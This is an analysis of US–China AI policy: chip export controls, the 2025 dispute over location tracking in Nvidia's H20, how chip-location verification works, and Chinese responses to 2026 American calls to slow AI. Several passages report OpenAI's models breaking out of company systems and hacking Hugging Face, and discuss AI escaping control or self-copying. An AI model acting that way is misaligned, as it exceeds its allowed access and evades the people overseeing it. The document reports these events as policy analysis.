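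American behaviour since 2025 has been a poor test of American intentions because Washington changed direction too often. An open return to the sliding scale, with a promise to raise the limits as American chips improved, would have been a better test. If Washington had kept that promise for several years, it would have been difficult to argue that it wanted the gap to grow. The H200 decision was a step in this direction, since Nvidia already had a newer generation of chips, but it came without any promise about the next generation. Even a reliable sliding scale would have kept China behind, so it could not have disproved the charge that Washington wanted to do so.

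Sullivan's speech also made it harder for the United States to reassure China. If the government had never announced its aim, it could have cited exemptions from the controls as evidence that the aim was limited. Because Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, Chinese officials are likely to see each exemption as a concession to industry or allies. To change their minds, a later administration would probably have to say how large a lead would be enough.

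### American inspections and the demand to lift controls first

The two countries have already had trouble over American monitoring of chips. Before or after a sale, the Bureau of Industry and Security may want to visit a Chinese buyer to confirm that it exists and is using the goods as promised, and the Chinese commerce ministry has to help arrange the visit. In October 2022, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* described getting the ministry to take part as "challenging to say the least".

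On the same day as the chip controls, the bureau set deadlines for these visits. If the host government did not allow a check within 60 days, the bureau would put the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it could begin moving the company to the much more restrictive Entity List. Officials from four American departments would make the final decision. That day the bureau added 31 organisations to the Unverified List and removed nine that had met its requirements.

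The friction over inspections is documented, but it is unclear why Chinese officials delayed visits. They may have done so because they saw the controls as containment, because they objected to foreign inspectors on principle, or because particular companies had something to hide. Still, the system gave them a reason to associate American inspections with punishment, because the inspectors worked for the government that both imposed the restrictions and judged the results.

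An AI agreement that relied on American inspectors would probably meet the same suspicion, although this is an inference. Inspectors would need a list of chips and their locations, which could also help Washington find smuggled chips, identify suppliers and see which Chinese factories were making progress. Harithas expects China to hide its chipmaking capacity in any case, so the United States would struggle to assess it accurately. Chinese companies that had bought restricted chips would be especially reluctant to declare them. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible location tracking in its H20 chip, which suggests that they already worry about what American hardware might reveal.

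As in the earlier bargaining example, this kind of distrust can prevent a deal that would otherwise be possible. Inspectors from a third country, or a joint body that could not pass its findings to export-control officials, might reduce it. Neither would help much if Chinese officials thought Washington would get the information anyway.

The controls also affect what China could accept in the agreement. If each country's stock of accelerators were frozen at the level Harithas projected for the end of 2025, the United States would keep an advantage of about three to one. Chinese negotiators who already suspected the United States of planning permanent dominance would have reason to see the freeze as the final step in that plan. American calls to slow AI met with similar suspicion in 2026. The negotiators could ask Washington to lift the controls before they accepted any limit, or demand the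 same ceiling for both countries. A ceiling at China's level would require the United States to stop using about two-thirds of its accelerators.

American negotiators, too, would have a reason to refuse to move first: if they lifted the controls and China broke the agreement, the additional chips would let it catch up faster, leaving inspectors less time to notice. The negotiators might agree to raise the limits on chip sales gradually as inspections succeeded, but Chinese officials would remember how often Washington had changed its rules since 2022 and would want something harder to reverse than a licensing policy.

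## The dispute over location tracking in Nvidia's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about "backdoors", or hidden ways into a device, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had modified the chip for the Chinese market. The regulator was partly reacting to members of the US Congress who wanted exported AI chips to report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. Its response suggests how Beijing might receive American equipment for monitoring an AI agreement.

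### From a smuggling bill to a summons

Smugglers usually get banned chips into China through a third country. A shell company in Malaysia, for example, buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources for tracing smuggled chips.

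Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. He planned a bill that would require chips to be tracked after sale and stop those without a proper licence from starting up. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Foster co-sponsored the House version. The act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips, according to the text published by Congress. It would also have the Commerce and Defense departments study other security mechanisms, according to a statement from Cotton's office, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*.

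In mid-July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States was keeping its best chips back but wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The idea was that programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to Huawei's. Lutnick was justifying the sale to Americans, but people in Beijing could hear him too. The draft bill in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), also dated 15 July, began with the statement that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. Later that month, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told officials to explore using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

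China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the H20 decision, CTV News reported in *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia had to explain itself and hand over supporting material.

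That evening Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. It later argued, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that chips should never have such features, because hospitals and air-traffic systems depend on the chips. But in August the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and that some senior leaders had found Lutnick's remark insulting. The report relied on unnamed sources, so the remark's influence is less certain than the discouragement.

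### How a chip can show where it is

Most proposals follow a method that Brass and Aarne described in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The method uses a secret key unique to each chip.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with its key, which shows which chip is answering.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.
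4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance: at most half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from southern China or from Malaysia on a slow network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an owner can add delay but not remove it. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one.

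A test in the same paper used 167 servers and placed one Nvidia chip within 270 km of its stated site and another within 44 km. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of 20 miles (32 km) at best. This accuracy is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near a border would need more accurate checks.

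The method would be cheap. Transformer cites estimates that updating the chips' firmware (their built-in software) might cost less than $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server.

A location check does not show who is using a chip, so it cannot reveal whether a data centre in Malaysia is renting its chips to a company in Shenzhen. It also does not show what the chip is computing or expose the data. A well-equipped cheat might be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. However, the checks still involve a mild form of the transparency-security trade-off, because an official who knew which company had bought each chip could learn from the replies roughly how many chips each company was running and where. The official might also notice when a large group of chips stopped responding.

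The method would not track H20s well within China unless someone ran servers there. Finding an H20 in China would not have shown that it was smuggled, because Washington had just allowed H20 sales there.

### Tracking and remote shutdown

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* distinguishes between a chip that only lets an outside authority find out where it is and a chip that works out its own location and restricts itself. The second kind could stop working in a banned country (geofencing). A kill switch would let someone turn the chip off remotely.

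The Chip Security Act requires only location verification, but its supporters have overstated how firmly it rules out other controls. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the act as "requiring" a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, so that clause alone would not stop a later government from demanding one under another law.

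Both functions also require the buyer to trust Nvidia's firmware updates. The engineer James Petrie told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that adding location checks through a firmware update would not be much work. An update could in principle locate chips Nvidia has already exported, which the Foundation for American Innovation counts as an advantage. To a Chinese buyer, this means an American company can write new functions for a chip years after selling it. The buyer could refuse an update, but would struggle to prove what it contained.

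The regulator was therefore largely right that Nvidia could build location tracking for its chips. It had much less evidence for its claim about remote shutdown. Foster had wanted chips that would not start without a licence, but a proposal to add such a lock is not evidence that the H20 already had one. The regulator cited American lawmakers and experts, and did not describe any flaw that Chinese engineers had found.

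### Sabotage, domestic chips or bargaining

Chinese officials had some reason to fear sabotage. The United States had nearly destroyed ZTE by cutting off its supply of chips, and an American congressman was now proposing chips with a mechanism that could stop them from starting. Officials planning for the worst could avoid the H20 without thinking a hidden switch was likely. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) described China's attitude to backdoors as "zero tolerance", but in the same article Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, was careful to say "if" when he discussed them.

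The regulator acted more mildly than that phrase suggests. It asked for an explanation but did not order companies to disconnect the H20s they already owned. Beijing later let companies apply to buy the H200. Officials who were sure that Nvidia's chips contained an American switch would probably not have allowed either. They may still have had doubts and tried to limit how many such chips China used, especially in sensitive systems.

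A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of what Beijing did than fear of sabotage does. Congress had been discussing tracking since May, but the Chinese regulator acted only after H20 sales resumed and Huawei again faced competition from Nvidia. Lutnick had also said publicly that the sales were meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which gave Beijing a reason to discourage purchases even if the chips were safe. The later rules on H200 purchases and on Chinese chipmaking equipment fit the same policy. The timing is not conclusive, because officials who feared sabotage would also have worried more when a large new supply of chips was about to arrive.

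Beijing may also have issued the summons to have something to concede in trade negotiations. American and Chinese negotiators had finished a round of talks in Stockholm two days earlier, and a summons is easy to issue and easy to drop. But if Beijing wanted better chips, it would probably have welcomed the H200 decision more warmly. Officials could have been bargaining over something else, such as chipmaking equipment, but there is little evidence of this beyond the timing.

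China probably discouraged H20 purchases mainly to support domestic chips, and its fear of backdoors was probably genuine enough to make a good public argument. A country that fears American chips also has more reason to build its own. Transformer warns that a tracking mandate could drive other foreign customers to Huawei out of the same fear.

### The bill and Nvidia's tracking tool in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the measure was "about winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Such statements from the bill's supporters gave Chinese officials explicit reason to see its purpose as hostile.

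In July senators prepared to add the act and two other bills on chips to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology and of hobbling Chinese companies. The statement Chow quotes is about supply chains and free trade, not backdoors. By then the embassy was objecting to a package of restrictions, and tracking was a small part of it.

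Nvidia changed its position too. In March its trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. In December 2025 it had already announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

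On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could prove the chips' locations in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool relies on signed reports that chips produce about themselves. Voltgrid News says only Nvidia's newer generations support these reports, so the tool would not cover the H20 in the same way.

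None of this contradicts Nvidia's 2025 denial, which concerned remote access and control. But a Chinese official who had doubted the denial would probably feel vindicated. In the same announcement, Nvidia described a new team of former government staff who would work with "stakeholders in the Intelligence and National Security community". Chinese readers who already saw American technology companies as part of the state could cite that description as evidence.

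According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the three bills to the defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 5 December. The Chip Security Act would now have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Another of the bills would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the Chinese market for its most closely watched chips is already very small.

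### Tracking that both countries could inspect

Under an AI agreement, each country could declare its large stocks of chips, and the other could also use the same signed replies and timed messages to check that the chips had not moved to a secret site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists location tracking as a possible method and rates it as highly feasible.

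The American bill would be a poor model for a reciprocal system because it applies only to exports. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized it as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". American officials would set the requirements, an American company would write the firmware, and a foreign buyer could lose its supply after a bad result. In a reciprocal system, chips in Virginia would respond to Chinese servers, and chips in Guangdong would respond to American ones. Engineers from both countries would examine the firmware and test the hardware, and neither government could change the firmware or hardware alone. American laboratories would have to accept equipment that Chinese engineers had helped to design, which many American officials would probably find as alarming as Beijing found the H20.

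Even then, Nvidia's keys would be a problem, since China would rely on an American company to vouch for which chips were genuine. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* avoids this by identifying a chip from its physical characteristics instead of a manufacturer's key. Its guarantees are weaker, and it works only if the chip's operator cooperates. A government that wanted to prove it was keeping an agreement would have a reason to cooperate at its declared sites, but the method could not find undeclared chips.

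A more ambitious proposal would build a secure processor, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes standard designs that several governments could trust. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements*, adding location checks to such a processor would probably take less than a year, but a strong version of the processor would make those checks unnecessary because the parties could govern the chips remotely. Beijing said it feared this kind of remote power in the H20, though here both countries would have agreed to the rules for using it. China would need much more confidence in the design than it would for a chip that only answered timed messages. These are researchers' proposals, and neither government has adopted one.

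Whether joint design would have satisfied Beijing in 2025 depends on which motive mattered most. Officials who feared sabotage might have been reassured if their own engineers could take the firmware apart, but those who wanted to protect Huawei would still have discouraged purchases. The latter group could, however, accept location checks in an agreement that also covered Chinese chips, without buying anything from Nvidia.

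## Chinese reactions to the American calls to slow AI in 2026

During 2026, some people building advanced AI in the United States began to call for slower development. They said they feared losing control of the technology, and some wanted the US government to coordinate a slowdown with China. The Chinese officials who replied in public mostly treated the calls as another attempt to hold China back. If Chinese officials had believed the warnings, the calls might have weakened the suspicion that American AI policy is a plan for permanent dominance. But official Chinese writing also expressed more alarm about AI's dangers that autumn, and the two countries' leaders began to discuss those dangers.

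### What the Americans asked for

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's systems and hacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models. Later that month, on 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 people signed, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

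On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He warned that the whole world, not just the United States, would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

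The essay's requests to slow AI and to limit China's access to chips are consistent from an American point of view, because a leading country can slow down more safely if nobody is about to overtake it. A Chinese official could read the same essay as a proposal that China accept fewer chips and a slower pace while the United States keeps its lead.

### The charge of fear-mongering

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that American "fear-mongering" would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Fortune, 2026). China's commerce ministry also criticised Amodei's essay.

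It is unclear which fear Guo was dismissing. In Fortune's account, he was describing the whole American debate, which by then included a former Anthropic researcher's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. ABC13 Houston's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents the ministry's remarks as a reply to Amodei's demand for limits on China. An American who read only Fortune's account might conclude that Beijing didn't believe AI was dangerous, while the Associated Press story suggests that Beijing objected to Amodei's description of China as the danger.

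Chinese press coverage fits the second interpretation better. On 10 September Guangming Online carried a Global Times report about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The passage Cowhig translated contains no mockery of the warning. A week later Global Times quoted critics who called Amodei's position "hostile" and "groundless", according to *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). Both stories were about Anthropic staff who feared AI, but Amodei had also asked for restrictions on China. The foreign ministry's statement, which came between the two stories, may have influenced the second.

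Liu Shaoshan, a director at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, told Global Times that Amodei might want to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly suspected Amodei of trying to consolidate control over AI, so Chinese hostility alone can't explain Liu's suspicion. However, a real slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales too, which weakens Liu's argument.

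An equal slowdown would favour the country in front, even if it were proposed sincerely. Suppose China is 12 months behind, the lower of the two figures DeepSeek's founder gave investors in May. If both countries halved their speed, Chinese laboratories would need 24 months instead of 12 to reach today's American level, and American laboratories would still be ahead at that point. Someone who feared AI and someone who wanted to preserve the American lead could both propose this, so the proposal alone is weak evidence of motive. By contrast, a limit on model capability set at today's American level would stop American laboratories first and leave Chinese ones free to catch up.

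The American government was not asking for a slowdown. On the day Guo spoke, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. A Chinese official who regards American companies as part of the state might still have read Amodei's essay as a statement of national strategy, but a more careful reader would have noticed that Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the American warnings within hours of each other.

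### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a journal run by the internet regulator that had summoned Nvidia in 2025. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026) found no sign that Chen had coordinated the timing with the American appeals. Chen could hardly have written and published a long policy essay overnight in reply to Amodei.

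金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out the six risks that Chen described:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten China's political system.
2. AI could find software flaws and carry out cyberattacks at great speed. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies could collect more secrets, partly because Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
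4. Countries with a lead in AI could cite national security to restrict technology, control industry standards and hold others back.
5. Biased or opaque systems could make it hard to say who was responsible for a decision, and the law could fall behind.
6. AI could transform warfare. Chen said it was already moving from a supporting to a key role, and gave the American and Israeli war with Iran as an example.

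The first three dangers on Chen's list come mainly from people who use AI against China, and the fourth describes American export controls. None is a machine that pursues its own goals and resists correction, which many of the Americans feared. If negotiators from the two countries agreed to "reduce the risks of AI", the Americans might expect to discuss runaway systems, while Chen's list would give the Chinese a reason to bring up chips.

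Chen also described AI as a contest. He opened the essay, translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for great-power rivalry. He wanted China to treat it as a strategic industry, rely on its own technology and mobilise the whole country's resources. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents his demand for better risk controls as a way to keep AI development healthy and orderly. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026), Sacha Halter argues that the Communist Party chiefly worries about how AI could affect its control of politics. An American who knew only that China's security minister was alarmed about AI would be mirror-imaging if they assumed he shared Amodei's fears.

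But Chen runs an intelligence service and naturally writes about spies and hostile forces. Other Chinese bodies had already warned about loss of control. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines. It raised the possibility of AI one day acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and competing with people for control. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles, and the framework has now reached version 3.0. Chinese experts therefore knew about the problem before the American appeals of 2026.

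The government is also turning some of these concerns into rules. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports that officials are drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Chinese safeguards are meant to cover agents that get around their controls or attack outside systems, which is roughly what OpenAI's models did in July. These measures would let companies keep developing AI quickly as long as they met the standard, so Beijing can take loss of control seriously and still see no need to slow down.

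### Eric Xu's case for going faster

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave a more sympathetic answer on 17 September. He told reporters in Shanghai that American developers had massive computing power, so they might see kinds of risk that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. He added that China had to balance developing AI against managing its risks.

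Unlike Liu, Xu seemed to accept that the Americans were reporting real risks. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reported that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise that Chinese laboratories can't yet perceive these risks. But Xu's conclusion was the opposite of Amodei's, and it is dangerous if the American warnings are right, because a company that waits for a risk to appear in its own models may find it only after building something it can't control. Chinese laboratories could also learn from American accidents without repeating them. OpenAI said that same week that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models.

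Xu has a commercial interest, since Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of the hardware needed to train advanced AI. But he said Huawei couldn't make enough of it to meet existing demand, so a faster race would not immediately bring the company many extra sales.

If Xu is right, part of the two countries' disagreement comes from a difference in experience that will shrink on its own. If Chinese laboratories are 12 to 18 months behind, they would start to see behaviour like OpenAI's July incident between mid-2027 and early 2028. Chinese executives who still dismissed loss of control after that would have to give another reason.

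### What Chinese readers had already seen

American fears about AI had reached a large Chinese audience well before the summer. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected Chinese coverage of four Western essays and described it in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), published in May. All four essays predicted superintelligent AI within a few years:

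- *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued that states might deter one another from building superintelligence
- *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between the United States and China
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of powerful AI

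The fellow found 61 mainland sources, mostly technology and finance outlets, accounts on the messaging service WeChat and threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. More than 20 sources covered *AI 2027* and more than 20 covered Amodei's essay, while 13 covered *Situational Awareness* and six covered *Superintelligence Strategy*. Most sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The fellow estimated that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each reached more than a million people.

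Chinese coverage took the danger of AI seriously. AI Era, a popular WeChat account, earnestly summarized Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant". One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front had already gone over a cliff. The fellow classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. Few Chinese writers therefore attacked it, but this does not mean that most agreed with it.

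Only 43% of these sources mentioned competition between the two countries, although it was central to all four essays. The share was 60% among sources on *AI 2027* but 18% among those on Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party with "large state entities".

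Individual editors probably made the omissions, since the original essays were freely accessible in China. Some may have feared trouble, and others may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Either way, a Chinese reader could learn in January about Amodei's fear of AI but miss the extent of his fear of China. In September the government drew attention to what the editors had removed.

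Chinese writers responded more favourably to an appeal that did not demand chip controls. In April Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI, with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the speakers. A widely republished Chinese commentary emphasised Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Sanders had little power to bring about such a treaty, so Chinese writers could praise the proposal without consequence.

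The study shows what interested readers could find, not what officials believed. State-affiliated outlets paid little attention to the four essays. The Paper, a state news site, covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank discussed another. The fellow suggests that ideas could still reach the government through academics, journalists and company researchers, who help to shape Chinese AI regulation. At the time, the fellow saw no coherent official position on transformative AI. By mid-September, the government had at least taken a position on slowing development. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that it rejected the idea even as it warned that AI threatened stability.

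### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). This is much closer to the American fear than anything on Chen's list. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

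The phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), which some Chinese readers take to mean a looser "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of an epidemic. A more literal translation of the English term would be 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), since *baozha* means an explosion like that of a bomb. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means recursive self-improvement that runs out of control, while a "burst" could be only a period of very fast progress. The two readings differ on how the danger described in the article would arise, but both keep its warning about human survival.

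*Qiushi* often publishes Xi Jinping's speeches, and its editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human extinction if they expected the leadership to reject it. But the journal also carries articles that do not announce policy, and some readers took this warning as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slower development. It came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and judging only from the dates, one purpose may have been to prepare officials for a conversation about AI.

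Two weeks later, *Qiushi*'s website republished a much calmer article from the *People's Daily*, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). In it, Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, listed loss of control alongside other risks such as fabricated answers and deepfakes. He proposed safety checks at every stage of a model's life, audits of high-risk systems and people ready to step in, and wrote that safety technology should develop in step with AI. He also quoted Xi's statement at the Shanghai AI conference in July that AI must always remain under human control.

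Zhang's headline phrase, 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), means "secure and controllable". Chinese officials have applied it to computer equipment for at least a decade, often to mean equipment that foreigners cannot tamper with or cut off. Zhang uses it more broadly to include preventable risks, traceable responsibility and effective regulation. An American who sees the phrase in a Chinese document might think it refers to a superintelligent system that obeys people, when the writer meant a Chinese-made chip.

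Meanwhile, some Chinese company leaders were talking openly about recursive self-improvement. The blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. If so, their leaders would see little need for a slowdown meant to prevent superintelligence, and would mainly notice its disadvantages for China.

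### Three summits and two sets of records

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. Economic and trade officials continued the talks in New York in mid-September, during the argument over Amodei's essay. The September summit in Washington produced the AI dialogue and the channel for reporting AI incidents.

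The two governments described the result differently, including the name of the dialogue. Edemilson Paraná (2026) summarised the Chinese account in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an opinion piece in the state magazine *Beijing Review*. In that account, the leaders agreed to make good use of dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, and said that the countries should draw on each other's strengths and not guard against each other. Paraná attributed the idea of an incident mechanism to American officials. "Misuse and abuse" describes what people do with AI, as most of Chen's risks do, and the remark about not guarding against each other could be a polite complaint about export controls.

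A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even if the two governments never agree about superintelligence. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers the way OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might suspect the American government of attacking. A quick explanation could help if they believed it, and they would have more reason to believe it if the Americans had already used the channel to report smaller incidents.

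In November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. It includes the more general principle that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

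In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The 2026 Shenzhen understanding is potentially much broader, because armed forces use AI for many other decisions, but there is less written evidence of what the leaders accepted. Neither government has published a definition of the guardrails, a limit on training or a plan for inspections, so a future American official who accused China of breaking the understanding would have trouble showing what China had agreed to.

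The records also let each government interpret "human control" in its own way. American researchers might think of a laboratory that can correct or shut down its model. Bessent meant a person in a military chain of command. To Chen, keeping AI under control includes stopping it from undermining the Party. Negotiators can agree on the phrase quickly because it leaves these differences unsettled, but inspectors couldn't check compliance without a shared definition.

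### Anthropic's delay

Besides asking others to slow down, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend). He also proposed an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Laboratories might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

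The proposed law would restrict American companies first, unlike the chip controls in Amodei's September essay. That should give a Chinese official who thinks Amodei only wants to hold China back some reason to reconsider. But Anthropic's six-week delay is only about 8 to 12% of a lead of 12 to 18 months, and the company has continued its smaller-scale research. Other American companies can also keep training while Anthropic waits. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A suspicious official could accept that the delay was real and still think it was too small to show anything about American aims.

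Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm a slowdown. A company can postpone one training run and use the same chips for experiments that make the next run better. Without access to Anthropic's records, Chinese officials would have to take the company's word for what it had given up, as Soviet officials had to take Nixon's when he renounced biological weapons.

### What each side changed its mind about

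On 14 September, China's foreign ministry dismissed American "fear-mongering", and on 16 November *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival. These statements do not necessarily show that Chinese leaders changed their minds in nine weeks, because the ministry and *Qiushi* have different jobs and the ministry may have been objecting to American claims about China. The warning was also not new to Chinese specialists, since China's first AI governance framework had raised the possibility of AI escaping control in 2024, but it has probably gained authority inside the Party.

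Chinese views of American motives changed much less. In September, officials and state media described the appeal to slow down as commercial self-interest or an attempt to contain China, and the *Qiushi* warning did not endorse it. The friendlier language of the summits reflects what the leaders wanted from each other, and neither summit record suggests that Beijing now trusts Washington's reasons for the chip controls. Xu was an exception. He took the American warnings at face value and used them to argue for speed.

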